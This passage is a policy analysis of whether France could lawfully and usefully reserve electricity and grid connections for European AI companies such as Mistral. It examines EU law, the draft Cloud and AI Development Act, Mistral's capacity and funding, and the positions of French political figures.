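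Autorité de la concurrence (2025) instead wants all companies to have access to suitable sites and to electricity, especially nuclear power, on terms that let them compete. This principle is an argument against a special price for Mistral, but also against letting a few hyperscalers contract for all the available sites and nuclear output, so it could justify limiting how much any one buyer takes. Such a limit would apply to companies of every nationality, though in practice the hyperscalers would reach it first.

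France could instead tax electricity that data centres use for non-European companies. A charge of €20 per megawatt-hour would raise about €175 million a year from a 1 GW site. In Mensch's model, that is only about 2% of the operator's gross margin, so an American company would probably pay it and stay, leaving no more grid connections for European firms. France would have no European model to follow, since the European Commission's 2026 grid proposal sets no EU-wide surcharge or discount for data centres, according to BTW Media.

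### Conditions on who uses the computers

The State could set a condition on who uses a data centre's computers, whoever owns the building. For example, it could agree to connect a data centre only if European AI companies used at least half of its power. This would address Chatelain's worry about losing the power for good, and it would apply to Campus IA, where hyperscalers are due to share the capacity with Mistral.

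Officials could check the condition because landlords commonly meter each tenant's electricity use for billing. They would also need to see rental contracts, since a tenant may rent out its own machines. If the rule applied only to the first tenant, a hyperscaler could still use the reserved power by renting machines from a European company like Nebius.

But a rule that also covered the final users of the computing would create other problems. Mensch told the deputies that about 75% of Mistral's revenue comes from Europe, so about a quarter comes from customers elsewhere, and he presented these exports as a strength. Microsoft has also agreed to spend billions on Mistral's computing infrastructure. If the reserved power could serve only European customers, Mistral would have to give up some of its best business or run it on other electricity.

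The State would do better to apply the control test to the company that sells the AI service, since that company earns most of the margin. A company that met the test could use reserved power to serve customers anywhere, but could not pass the computing on to another AI or cloud company that fails it. Mistral could then serve an American bank but could not rent raw computing capacity to Microsoft. The rule would be harder to apply if a European company sold an American model under its own brand and most of the revenue went back to the United States as licence fees. Officials would have to cap these fees or exclude services that depend mainly on a foreign model.

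A strict rule could also leave French users more dependent on data centres abroad. Groupe de travail numérique (2026), a working group set up by the government, reports that more than half of the electricity behind French digital use is consumed in other countries. Many French customers will keep buying American services for some time. If American companies cannot get power in France, they will supply those services from Spain, Sweden or the United States, and France will lose the electricity sales as well as the margin.

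## Would European law allow it?

Mensch thinks European law would not allow it. According to the Assemblée nationale's record, he told the deputies in May that access to electricity in Europe rests on a fundamental principle of neutrality.

He is right about a reservation based on nationality. If France gave grid connections only to companies under European control, the courts would almost certainly strike down the rule. But France may prefer some electricity users to others for certain reasons, a few of which would help Mistral. The EU could also go further than France can alone.

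### Access to the grid

EU electricity law, mainly the 2019 electricity directive, uses the term "non-discrimination" rather than "neutrality". Article 6 requires grid operators to give customers access at published prices, "objectively and without discrimination between system users". An operator that lacks capacity may refuse access, but only for objective technical and economic reasons, which do not include a customer's nationality. Article 4 lets customers buy from the supplier of their choice. France therefore could not forbid Amazon to buy French electricity, although Article 4 does not oblige EDF to offer everyone the same contract.

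Article 6 concerns the use of the grid, while Mistral's difficulty is getting connected to it. In *Sabatauskas* (2008), a Lithuanian case under an earlier directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that the article on access did not cover connection. This left governments some freedom to decide which network a customer joins, as long as their reasons were objective and non-discriminatory. France thus has more room to reorder its queue than Mensch's answer suggests, but it cannot do so by nationality.

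The directive also has a public-service exception, Article 9, which lets a government impose obligations on electricity companies to protect the security, quality or price of supply, or the environment. The government may suspend the access rule where it would obstruct such an obligation. But the obligations must be non-discriminatory, and support for a domestic AI industry is not among the listed purposes. The article concerns the security of electricity supply, which would weaken a French argument that Europe needs a secure supply of AI.

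### Why an American subsidiary counts as European

Under Article 54 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a company is entitled to the same treatment as an EU national if it is formed under a member state's law and has its registered office, head office or main place of business in the EU. Article 49 lets such a company set up in another member state on the same terms as local companies. Neither article mentions shareholders, so an Irish company owned by Microsoft has the same rights under them as one owned by Irish investors. The Court of Justice confirmed this in *Felixstowe Dock* (2014), a British tax case about a group with its parent in Hong Kong.

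The closest ruling to Mensch's problem concerns Hungary's decision to stop Xella, a Hungarian building-materials company, from buying a gravel quarry business because a company in Bermuda ultimately controlled the Xella group. Hungary said it was protecting the supply of raw materials to local builders. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that blocking the purchase breached freedom of establishment. It contrasted gravel with energy, where security of supply can be a fundamental interest of society. France would have a better case than Hungary if it were protecting the country's electricity supply, but reserving nuclear power for European AI firms would protect those firms' share of it.

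Article 49 may not protect every American company. It requires a link between at least two member states, which a French data-centre company owned directly by an American parent might not have. This is legally debatable, and it would probably not help France for long, because large American groups often hold their European businesses through Ireland, Luxembourg or the Netherlands, and others could reorganise to do the same.

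This is a problem for the definitions that Mistral's representatives proposed. France could lawfully require a registered office in the EU, but it cannot by itself apply a test of who controls the company, which is the test that would achieve what Mensch wants.

The EU can restrict companies based on who owns or controls them, and already does in some industries. To hold an EU operating licence, an airline must be majority-owned and effectively controlled by member states or their nationals, unless an agreement with another country provides otherwise. Under Article 53 of the electricity directive, a company controlled from outside the EU may run a transmission grid only if this does not endanger security of supply. EU legislators adopted both rules for the whole Union. Member states can screen foreign takeovers themselves, but France's procedure covers purchases of existing businesses, and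 most of the data centres at issue have not been built yet.

### Keeping the surplus in France

Reserving the surplus itself would be open to challenge under Article 35 of the treaty, which prohibits restrictions on exports of goods between member states. The Court treats electricity as goods. Romania once required its generators to offer all their available electricity on a domestic market. In *Hidroelectrica* (2020), the Court held that this restricted exports and went further than Romania needed to secure its supply. An order requiring EDF to reserve part of its output for buyers in France would be at least as hard to defend.

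EDF may still choose to sell more of its power to data centres in France. This reduces exports, as any new French demand for electricity does, but it is not an export restriction. The legal difficulty starts when the State makes the choice for EDF or for the customers.

### EDF's long contracts and the Exeltium precedent

EDF can sign long contracts with large customers, within limits that the European Commission set out in two cases. In December 2008 the Commission formally objected to EDF's contracts with large industrial users in France. It suspected EDF, the dominant supplier, of tying up so much demand for so long that rival suppliers had too few customers to compete for. It also objected to clauses that restricted customers' resale of electricity.

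The Commission closed the case in March 2010 without finding that EDF had broken the law. In return, EDF made binding commitments for ten years:

- Other suppliers could compete for an average of 65% of the electricity EDF had under contract with these customers, and at least 60% in any year.
- New contracts would last at most five years, unless the customer could leave without penalty.
- EDF would remove the restrictions on resale.

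Exeltium, the consortium of heavy industrial users, got a much longer contract, of 24 years. The Commission had doubts about the first version but decided in 2008 not to pursue the matter, after the companies changed the terms so that members could leave early and resell their power. That decision carries less legal weight than a judgment, but it shows that the Commission can accept a very long nuclear contract when the buyers keep some freedom.

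Both cases protected suppliers that compete with EDF, so neither settles whether EDF may prefer European customers. They are more relevant to contract terms, because EDF's current nuclear contracts are also long, with Data4's running for twelve years. The 2010 commitments have expired, but Article 102 of the treaty still prohibits the abuse of a dominant position. A single 40 MW contract is unlikely to raise objections, but committing several gigawatts for more than a decade could revive the Commission's earlier complaint about long contracts.

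Resale is the harder problem because the Commission made EDF stop banning it. A ban would be the obvious way to keep a European firm from reselling its cheap reserved power. EDF could avoid needing one by charging the market price, since the buyer would then gain little by reselling.

Article 102 also restricts a dominant company from treating similar customers differently. In *MEO* (2018), a Portuguese case about royalties, the Court held that a price difference is abusive only if it can distort competition between the customers. A difference that doesn't significantly affect their costs may be harmless. Electricity is about 6% of the yearly cost in Mensch's model, so a small discount for Mistral might well be lawful. No court has applied this reasoning to AI companies. Refusing to offer Amazon a nuclear contract would be legally riskier than a discount.

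### Discounts and State aid

A discount that passes the competition rules may still be unlawful State aid. Article 107 defines aid as an advantage that a government gives to selected companies from public resources, where this threatens competition and affects trade between member states. EDF is state-owned, but its discounts count as aid only if the government was involved in the decision and a private seller would not have offered the same terms. A cheap tariff that ministers created for European AI firms would very probably meet both conditions.

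Italy did something similar when it subsidised electricity for two Alcoa aluminium smelters. In 2009 the Commission ordered Italy to recover part of the money, and the EU courts upheld the decision. France could ask for approval first, but it could not pay the aid until the Commission agreed.

The Commission does allow governments some room to lower electricity prices. Under the framework it adopted in June 2025, they could reduce the price on half of an eligible company's consumption, to no less than €50 per megawatt-hour. The scheme was designed for energy-intensive industries such as metals and chemicals. Even if data centres qualified, it would save them little in France. At the 2024 average price of €58 per megawatt-hour, the largest discount would be €8 on half the electricity. For a 1 GW site, that is €35 million a year, or about 0.4% of the yearly cost in Mensch's model.

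An earlier grid connection is less likely to count as State aid, provided the company pays the usual charges, because the State gives up no money. This is an interpretation of the general rules, and the courts do not appear to have tested it on data centres. It suggests that an earlier connection, the most valuable thing France could offer Mistral, is also the easiest to defend under State-aid law, as long as France awards it for a lawful reason.

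The same rules will affect who can buy power from the planned reactors, because the Commission still has to approve France's support for the first six. Under its 2024 approval of Czech aid for a new reactor at Dukovany, the owner must sell at least 70% of the output on the open market over the plant's life, and may sell the rest only through objective, transparent and non-discriminatory auctions. The Commission might require similar conditions for France, in which case European AI firms could bid for the new power, but the government could not reserve it for them.

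### What the French competition authority wants

France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, has examined data centres and electricity more directly than any court has. The main concern in its *Competition issues surrounding the energy and environmental impact of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025) is the power of the largest companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft own about 58% of the world's hyperscale data-centre capacity and can negotiate terms that smaller companies cannot match. Several companies told the authority they feared that the biggest operators would book more electricity capacity than they needed, which would leave less for competitors and might raise prices.

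Mistral can draw support from the study's principle that sites and nuclear power must not go only to the biggest operators, but not from its advice on EDF. The authority and the energy regulator both warned that EDF's long-term nuclear contracts must not lead to discrimination, refusal to supply or the exclusion of competitors from the market for large industrial customers. EDF would risk discrimination and refusal to supply if it turned away a buyer because its parent company is American. The study is not a ruling, and the authority still regards a shortage of capacity in France as hypothetical. But the authority can enforce Article 102 itself, so EDF has good reason to take the warning seriously.

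Since May 2025, according to the study, RTE has set aside 3.1 GW at four sites for nine months under the State's fast track. Officials chose the sites for their area, their distance from the highest-voltage lines and the grid's ability to deliver a lot of power quickly. None of these criteria concerns the user, so a legal dispute would be over which companies could use the reserved capacity.

### Security as a justification

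Public security can justify measures that the treaty would otherwise forbid. In *Campus Oil* (1984), the Court accepted that Ireland could make importers buy some of their petroleum products from the country's only refinery, because a modern state cannot function without fuel. The Court has since kept this exception narrow. A government must point to a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society, and it may not invoke security for purely economic ends.

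Mensch's main argument, that the profit from AI would leave Europe, is economic and would not meet the test, however large the sums. He also warns that a foreign supplier can cut off access. That argument is about security, and it became stronger when Europeans lost access to Anthropic's latest models in June 2026.

France could therefore try to reserve power for AI that the armed forces, hospitals or emergency services depend on. It would have to show that a milder measure, such as an ordinary contract with a European supplier, would not be enough. The reserve might not have to be large. Mensch told the deputies that Mistral needs tens of megawatts to train its models, and essential public services would use only part of Mistral's capacity for running them. France would find it very hard to justify reserving a gigawatt on the same grounds if most of it served private companies.

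### Criteria that do not mention nationality

France has more freedom if it chooses projects for reasons unrelated to their owners. The Commission encourages member states to consider whether a project is ready and suits the grid, instead of relying purely on first come, first served. But since *Sotgiu* (1974), the Court has treated a neutrally worded rule that works mainly against foreigners as hidden discrimination, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is no stricter than that aim requires. If a minister announced that a new criterion would keep American firms out, their lawyers could use the statement as evidence of discrimination.

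A limit on how much capacity one group may hold in an area is probably the safest criterion, because its purpose is clearly to protect competition. Criteria borrowed from industrial policy can give odd results. French law generally treats a company as electricity-intensive if it uses more than 2.5 kilowatt-hours for each euro of value it adds. In Mensch's model, a 1 GW site uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours a year and earns about €17 billion, or half a kilowatt-hour per euro of revenue. It would qualify only if its value added were about a fifth of its revenue or less. Because an AI company earns so much from each unit of electricity, it fails a test that a smelter passes easily.

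### The Cloud and AI Development Act

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act*, which could change some of these rules. The act aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and reduce its dependence on foreign cloud companies. European providers' share of their home cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered.

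The Act is not yet law, and the Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on a text. *Cloud and AI development act* (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), last updated on 18 November, lists it as legislation in progress. The Parliament presented a report on the proposal on 11 November, according to *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (Euronews, 2026). *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (Euronews, 2026) reports that members of the Parliament want the law to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help European companies grow.

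Ownership matters in the Commission's draft mainly where public bodies buy cloud services. It does not decide who gets a site or electricity.

| Part of the draft | What it offers | Role of European ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration zones for data centres | Permits within 12 months and better grid planning | None |
| Strategic data-centre projects | Special status and possible State support | None, though use of European-designed or European-made chips or servers can help |
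| Frontier AI priority projects | Computing time on public machines | No explicit test of private ownership, but at least three member states must take part |
| Assurance levels for cloud services | Recognition needed to sell to public bodies | Foreign control matters at the higher levels |
| Public purchasing | Contracts for cloud and AI | Buyers must consider the value added in the EU |

The draft Act's acceleration zones come closest to Mensch's request. Every member state where companies are building data centres would have to designate at least one within six months of the law entering into force. But under Article 11, governments would have to ensure that companies get resources in the zones on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms", without speculative reservations or practices that shut out competitors. The draft does not define "resources", but if the word includes electricity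 and grid capacity, as seems likely, the Act would confirm the neutrality principle at the sites where a reservation would be most useful. It would also give Mistral grounds to complain if a hyperscaler booked a whole zone and left it unused.

Connect Europe (2026), the association of large European telecoms companies, wants to change this part. It warns that a few large companies could crowd out strategically important projects because smaller ones cannot raise as much money. It asks officials to consider a project's value for European technological sovereignty when they speed up procedures and when they choose strategic projects. Such an amendment would give France the legal basis it now lacks for a preference. The State-aid and competition rules would still apply, since the draft explicitly leaves them in force.

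### Buying AI instead of reserving power

Mistral itself emphasises public purchasing. Audrey Herblin-Stoop told the deputies that a European preference in public purchasing would be an imperfect way to create opportunities for European companies. The preference would not reserve electricity, but long public contracts would help Mistral borrow and so compete for sites and power. Mensch estimated that public customers provide about 20% of Mistral's software revenue, half of it from France.

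The draft EU Cloud and AI Development Act sorts cloud services into four levels by how well they are protected from foreign interference. The law firm CMS, in *Balancing sovereignty and innovation*, sees a shift from judging how services operate to judging who controls them. In *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, Peters (2026) gives the objection of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon and Google. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, most of those who call the proposal discriminatory are from outside the EU.

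Irion and Warso (2026) argue in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that the proposed act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help build up European alternatives. The details of the draft support this view. Public bodies would need only the lowest of the four levels for most purchases, and cloud companies would assess themselves against it. The stricter levels would apply where a government finds that an activity matters for public order. Even at the third level, the EU could admit services controlled from countries it considers trustworthy. American companies could therefore keep much of their public business, depending on how governments conduct their risk assessments.

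### Obligations to the United States and Japan

EU law protects Microsoft's Irish subsidiary as a European company, and world trade law also protects it because its owner is American. The World Trade Organization's agreement on services covers local businesses that foreign companies own or control. A government must treat these businesses no worse than domestic ones in the sectors it has opened, which for the EU include computer services. A rule that gave data-centre power only to European-owned firms would probably breach this obligation, although no WTO panel has ruled on such a case. The agreement has a security exception, but in a 2019 dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a panel ruled that it could review a government's use of the equivalent exception for goods.

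Public purchasing falls largely outside that agreement. Under a separate one, which the EU, the United States and Japan have joined, each government opens only the purchases it has listed, so a preference for European AI in public contracts is easier to defend than one in electricity supply. France would still have to check each type of contract.

The trade agreement between the EU and Japan, in force since 2019, gives SoftBank further protection because it promises Japanese investors the same treatment as European ones, with listed exceptions. The EU has no equivalent agreement with the United States, but a 1959 treaty between France and the United States promises American companies the same treatment as French ones in most kinds of business.

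The United States might apply direct pressure, which it has shown it prefers, instead of bringing a legal case. WTO disputes are slow, and the organisation's appeals body has not functioned since 2019. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies in retaliation for EU digital rules, and named Mistral among the possible targets. If France reserved power for Mistral's benefit, the company could therefore lose customers in America.

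## Could European AI firms use the power if it were reserved?

European AI firms could use only a small part of the reserved power today. Mistral, the most likely user, will have about 80 MW of computing capacity at the end of 2026 if its plans have held. A lack of money and committed customers limits the company more than a lack of electricity does. Electricity could become the tighter limit around 2028, when Mistral hopes to need hundreds of megawatts and richer companies may already hold the best sites.

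### Mistral's data centres

In May, Mensch told the Assemblée nationale that Mistral had a 25 MW cluster in Sweden and planned an 80 MW centre in France for 2027. The company was also preparing a 44 MW data centre on the outskirts of Paris, with 13,800 Nvidia chips. IO+'s *Why Mistral's 830M raise is a win for European autonomy* said it would open in the second quarter of 2026. The opening may have slipped a little, since *‘Getting control where we can’* (Gerut, 2026) reported in June that 50 MW of Mistral's own computing was due that summer.

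On 28 May the company announced another 10 MW at Les Ulis, also near Paris. RTÉ's *Mistral defends military AI, expands data centres* describes this as part of a €4 billion programme and gives targets of 200 MW by the end of 2027 and 1 GW by 2030. In August, Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) put the 2030 target at "up to" 1 GW.

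| Site or target | Capacity | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 25 MW | In place by May 2026 | Assemblée nationale |
| Outskirts of Paris | 44 MW | Planned for mid-2026 | IO+ |
| Les Ulis | 10 MW | Planned for late 2026 | RTÉ |
| New French centre | 80 MW | 2027 | Assemblée nationale |
| All sites | 200 MW | End of 2027 | RTÉ |
| All sites | Up to 1 GW | 2030 | Mistral AI |

The four sites add up to 159 MW, so Mistral still has to find about 40 MW for 2027. On 12 May Mensch told the deputies that Mistral would reach its largest target, 1 GW, by 2029, but sixteen days later the company gave the date as 2030. Mensch estimates that France's spare power will be gone in 2028, so a reservation would have to hold electricity for Mistral for about two years after that.

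The gigawatt target covers all of Europe, so not all of the capacity has to be in France. Mensch told the deputies that Mistral can serve customers from several 100 MW sites. Only model training needs a very large number of chips in one place. Mistral can therefore look for medium-sized connections in several countries and doesn't have to win the 400 MW sites that SoftBank and others want.

Mistral's sales also suggest it has about as much capacity as its customers can pay for. It expects $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of 2026, which is what 50 MW would earn in Mensch's model. Training takes some tens of megawatts more, but some of the revenue comes from software that customers run on their own machines. More electricity would help Mistral little until its sales grow.

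### What 1.8 GW would cost

Suppose France reserved a fifth of the 9 GW surplus that Mensch cited, which is one way to read Dufourcq's 20%. That would be 1.8 GW, nearly twice what Mistral hopes to have in all of Europe by 2030. At Mensch's $50 billion per gigawatt, European firms would have to spend $90 billion over five years to use it.

Orrick (2026), the law firm that advises Mistral on its funding, lists rounds of €105 million, €385 million, €600 million, €1.7 billion and €3 billion, which total €5.8 billion, or about $6.7 billion. The $90 billion bill would be thirteen times all the equity Mistral has raised, nearly four times its valuation and ninety times its annual revenue. Anthropic could raise that amount by selling less than a tenth of its shares at its current valuation.

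Little of Mistral's equity is available for data centres. Mensch told the deputies that the company is spending €1 billion on research and development this year. Its chief financial officer, Johan Bergqvist, said the money from the September round would go towards Mistral's models and frontier research, as Landauro and Howcroft reported for Reuters.

Companies usually borrow much of the cost of a data centre, and Mistral has started to, with a loan that paid for the chips near Paris (Laurent, 2026, *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU*). But if lenders covered 80% of the $90 billion, the owners would still have to find $18 billion, almost three times what Mistral has raised since 2023.

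Mensch's price may overstate the cost of Mistral's own sites. If the €4 billion programme pays for the full 200 MW, the cost is about $23 billion per gigawatt, and 1.8 GW would need $42 billion. That is still six times all of Mistral's equity, and the programme may not cover the full cost.

The smaller target of 1 GW is more realistic but still very ambitious. Bergqvist calls Mistral the fastest-growing company in Europe. To reach $20 billion in annual sales by the end of 2030, it would have to slightly more than double its sales every year for four years. Some young AI companies have grown faster than that, but few companies of any kind have sustained that rate for so long.

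### Power held back but not used

If the reservation started in 2028, Mistral would have at most 175 MW in France, according to its own plans. If no other European firm took any of the power, about 1.6 GW, or 14 TWh a year, would go unused.

EDF would keep exporting most of that power, earning about €800 million a year at the average 2024 export price, and France would be no worse off than it is today.

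If 1.6 GW sat idle, France would be worse off than if another company had used the grid connections. In the breakdown of Mensch's model given earlier, a data centre's buildings, staff and equipment other than Nvidia's cost about $2.4 billion a year per gigawatt. France would therefore lose part of almost $4 billion a year in spending, plus taxes. The loss would be much smaller at first, because large sites fill slowly.

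Holding connections for European firms therefore wastes little capacity for a year or two but a lot later. A reservation that grew with the firms' plans would waste less than one that held 1.8 GW from the start. For example, France could hold 200 MW in 2028 and 1 GW in 2030, and release whatever capacity the firms had not financed by then.

### Other European buyers

OVHcloud, the largest French cloud company, already has more power than it uses, and reserved electricity would not solve its financial problems. According to EconoTimes' *OVHcloud Reports 110 MW Available as AI Model Timetable Diverges* (2026), it had 250 MW connected to its data centres in October, of which 110 MW was available for expansion. Some of this is outside France. At Mensch's price, filling 110 MW with AI equipment would cost about €4.7 billion, four times OVHcloud's yearly revenue. The company has just reported annual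 cash flow after debt costs of only €25 million, its first positive figure since it listed on the stock market. It is also paying more for memory and storage.

Several other French companies have formed a consortium called AION to bid for one of the EU's AI gigafactories, very large computing centres that the EU will help to fund. The members are Ardian, Artefact, Bull, Capgemini, iliad, Orange, Scaleway and EDF itself. The EU wants each gigafactory to hold around 100,000 advanced chips, which would need about 200 MW using Mensch's figure of two kilowatts per chip. Orange's separate venture with Morrison aims for 400 MW.

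With Mistral's gigawatt, these plans add up to about 1.6 GW of European demand around 2030, close to the 1.8 GW in the example. But part of Mistral's share will be in Sweden, AION has yet to win its bid, and none of the three has shown that it can pay for its full plan. Nebius could probably fill a large site sooner because of its contract with Meta, but the reserved power would then serve an American customer.

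### Demand and public purchasing

Mensch gave the deputies much the same diagnosis when he said that Mistral would pay more for sites if it could foresee more demand. But when asked elsewhere in the hearing whether AI was a bubble, he seemed to say the opposite, replying that the shortage was in supply rather than demand and that many customers were asking for more tokens than they had planned. He listed chips, memory, motherboards, hard drives, helium and electricity as scarce. The two answers are consistent if the first was about commitments for future years and the second was about current orders. Customers may want more tokens this month, but a lender financing a data centre for five years needs to know that they will still be buying in 2031.

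The European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, takes a similar view. It is considering a loan of about €1 billion for a €3 billion Mistral computing project in France and Sweden. The bank's *TECH-EU MISTRAL AI GPU PROJECT FINANCING* (2026) attributes underinvestment by European companies to high initial costs, uncertain demand and uncertainty about how long the equipment will keep its value. It does not list electricity among the causes. A bank will naturally stress obstacles that a loan can remove, but this is still the most direct outside evidence on what holds Mistral back.

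Since May, Mistral has found a way to get some of the commitments it needs. In August it began selling "European Compute Units", which oblige customers to pay for computing that Mistral has yet to build. The first five buyers were ASML, Amadeus, Capgemini, Caisse des Dépôts and CMA CGM. They committed for around five years with no early exit, according to *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026). The five are unlikely to have ordered anything near a gigawatt, since each would have to spend about $4 billion a year. They are also not typical customers, since ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, is a large shareholder in Mistral, and Caisse des Dépôts is a French state institution.

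Microsoft has also committed to using part of Mistral's new European capacity, as Microsoft and Mistral (2026) announced in July. The companies did not disclose the deal's value or the amount of computing, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft strikes 'multi-billion dollar' deal for Mistral's AI computing power*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Microsoft to fund Mistral’s European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*, reports that customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, also gain access to Mistral's French data centres. An American hyperscaler is thus supplying some of the demand that Mensch said Europe was too slow to provide.

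Mensch would rather the demand came from governments, so Mistral asks for a European preference in public purchasing. He told the deputies that public demand makes up nearly 50% of Europe's GDP. That figure is roughly total public spending, which includes pensions and salaries. Public purchasing is about 14% of the EU's GDP, or €2.5 trillion a year.

This is still far more than Mistral needs. If public bodies bought a quarter of the output of a 1 GW operator, they would pay it about €4.3 billion a year, less than 0.2% of their purchases. That is about 25 times what they pay Mistral today, assuming a fifth of its revenue is public. Officials would have to find that much useful work for AI, and the purchase makes sense only if the service is good value.

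Long public contracts would help Mistral borrow without leaving any grid connection idle, and governments can sign them without waiting for a change in EU law. Luxembourg has a framework contract with Mistral that covers its central administration, while Mensch said the company did nothing on that scale in French ministries. Luxembourg has since become a shareholder, according to Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* (2026).

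### American chips and foreign capital

At two kilowatts per chip, 1.8 GW would power 900,000 chips, 65 times as many as Mistral has bought for its site near Paris. Nearly all of them would have to come from Nvidia or another American company. Gerut reports that Timothée Lacroix, Mistral's chief technology officer, said in June that "there is no equivalent in Europe". He thought it was too early for Mistral to design its own chip.

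A reservation would therefore give European firms control of their power supply, but they would still depend on the United States for chips, which cost far more. If the American government restricted chips as it restricted Anthropic's models in June, European firms would have reserved power but no chips to run on it. For now, they compete for scarce chips with the same American companies, most of which can order far more at once.

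Mistral's venture-capital investors are American and held less than 30% of the company in May, according to Mensch. He told the deputies that the fund managers' share of any profit goes to the United States, while some of the investors' share comes back to Europe because American funds raise money around the world. In its policy paper, Mistral says that Europe accounts for only 5% of global venture-capital funds, compared with 52% for the United States.

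Mensch's figure predates the September round, in which investors bought about 14% of the company. Samsung of South Korea led the round, and the American firms BlackRock and PSG Equity took part. The Scaleup Europe Fund also took part. The European Commission set up the fund so that large technology companies would not have to raise money abroad. It has roughly €5 billion, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*. At Mensch's price, the whole fund would pay for little more than 0.1 GW.

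Mistral is still a European company, since no outside investor is known to control it. But it would need far more outside money to use 1.8 GW, and on present evidence much of that would come from America, Asia or the Gulf. Raising more there would leave less of the profit in Europe and might make it harder for Mistral to pass a test of European control.

### If richer buyers get there first

Mensch replies that Europe cannot wait for demand and capital to arrive, because companies that can afford to build ahead of demand will take the sites first. If European buyers later wanted a European supplier, that supplier would have nowhere to build. On this view, it is worth letting reserved power sit idle for two years so that buyers have that choice later.

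The argument is plausible for sites and grid connections. The queue of French data-centre projects has roughly quadrupled in under two years, and a lease on EDF's land can run for decades, far longer than AI chips last. A tenant keeps its grid connection when it replaces its chips, so the replacement doesn't free up capacity for a later entrant.

There is less evidence that a lack of electricity keeps customers with American suppliers. European cloud companies lost about half their share of their home market between 2017 and 2022, when France had no shortage of grid connections like today's. Customers stayed with the large American companies for other reasons, such as the range of services and the trouble of moving. This supports Mensch's view that early leaders are hard to dislodge, but it also suggests that reserved power alone wouldn't win customers back.

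Companies can also rent computing from a competitor. Hürriyet Daily News cites Anthropic's deal in May with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, and Microsoft's agreement with Mistral is another example. A European firm could similarly rent machines in an American-owned data centre in France. But it would have to give the owner part of its margin, and the owner could refuse to renew when it needed the machines itself.

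Some sites become available again. Fluidstack gave up its French project before building it, and RTE's planned rules should free connections that other developers are not using. But no very large AI data centre is running in France yet, so nobody has tried to recover one from a hyperscaler. The risk that a site can't be recovered is greatest once the tenant has moved in, so France has to set any conditions before then, even if European firms are not ready to build.

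### Mistral's interest and its ties to EDF

Mistral would benefit directly from the rule. With fewer rich bidders, it would pay less for sites, and a guaranteed connection would make borrowing easier. It might also get more time to find customers without losing its place. Mensch's economic argument may still be right, but he is asking the State to restrict his competitors, and officials should check his figures with that in mind.

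Mistral also sells to EDF, the company that might supply it with power. Under their five-year agreement, Mistral and EDF plan to train chatbots that can search the technical records of the whole French nuclear fleet. EDF keeps its data, and the tools will be separate from the systems that control the plants. In the announcement, EDF's chief executive, Bernard Fontana, said the partnership strengthened the company's digital sovereignty.

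Mistral supplies EDF with AI tools, but there is no sign that EDF has given it cheaper electricity or a site in return. EDF's partners in the AION bid are iliad, Orange and Scaleway, which is iliad's cloud company. Scaleway rents out AI computing and would compete with Mistral for the reserved power. If the State asked EDF to favour European AI firms, EDF would therefore be choosing which of its own business partners to favour.

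## Who supports a reservation, who opposes it, and what has been decided?

By early December 2026, France had adopted no rule reserving electricity or grid connections for European AI firms. Several presidential candidates favour some kind of preference, and a parliamentary inquiry has proposed a moratorium that would stop most planned data centres. The government still welcomes investors from any country.

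### What the presidential candidates want

Giving European companies preferential access to French electricity has support across most of French politics. In July, Marzolf and Herrero reported that the Greens, two former prime ministers from the right (Édouard Philippe and Dominique de Villepin) and the main far-right party, the National Rally, all wanted this "in one way or another". They can easily agree on the general idea because preferential access could mean a quota, a better place in the grid queue or just sympathetic treatment from EDF.

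Philippe has warned that France and the EU risk "vassalisation" in AI, and in June he promised heavy investment in the technology, according to Kloetzli. He could pursue those aims by reserving electricity for AI firms, but also by creating a large public fund for them without reserving any. Vincent Thiébaut, a deputy from Philippe's party, sat on the parliamentary inquiry. When its members discussed the final report, he agreed that Parliament should debate energy, then brought up a company that designs small reactors. He seemed more interested in producing more power than in rationing it.

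Jordan Bardella, the National Rally's president, has called AI a major matter of "national sovereignty". Mensch wants the power reserved for European firms, but a party that puts the nation first might prefer French ones. Favouring only French firms would shut out companies such as Evroc of Sweden. EU law forbids that even more clearly than it forbids discrimination against American-owned companies. Neither the National Rally nor Villepin appears to have published a proposal specifying which firms would qualify or how much power they would get.

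The Greens have been much more specific, because the inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, is one of their deputies. In her leaflet on the inquiry, *Face à l'ultra domination des empires de la tech*, she calls it unacceptable for hyperscalers to take France's land and energy and most of the value. Mensch could agree with that, but her alternative is different from his. In *Les conclusions de 6 mois d'enquête sur nos vulnérabilités numériques*, published the day the report came out, she called for an open and decentralised model built on digital commons, meaning software and other resources that anyone can use and improve. Mistral publishes some open models, but it also plans a gigawatt of its own computing.

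François Ruffin, a left-wing candidate who was not on Politico's list, has adopted the idea of a moratorium and called for one at a press conference on 9 October, according to Batiactu's *François Ruffin propose un moratoire sur les datas centers non souverains* (2026). Ruffin represents part of the Somme, the department where SoftBank wants to build at Le Bosquel. His campaign's programme, Nous Président !'s *Plan DATA CENTERS* (2026), accepts that France needs its own computing capacity for researchers, public bodies and companies. It objects that the State gives developers faster connections, favourable electricity prices and a lower electricity tax without asking for anything in return. The State could attach conditions to these advantages, but conditions based on ownership would still run into EU law.

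Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the hard left, speaks of "digital decolonisation" from the United States. The conservative Republicans use similar language. *Data centers* (Poussart, 2026) quotes Christophe Gomart, one of the party's members of the European Parliament, as saying Europe has become a "digital colony" of the United States.

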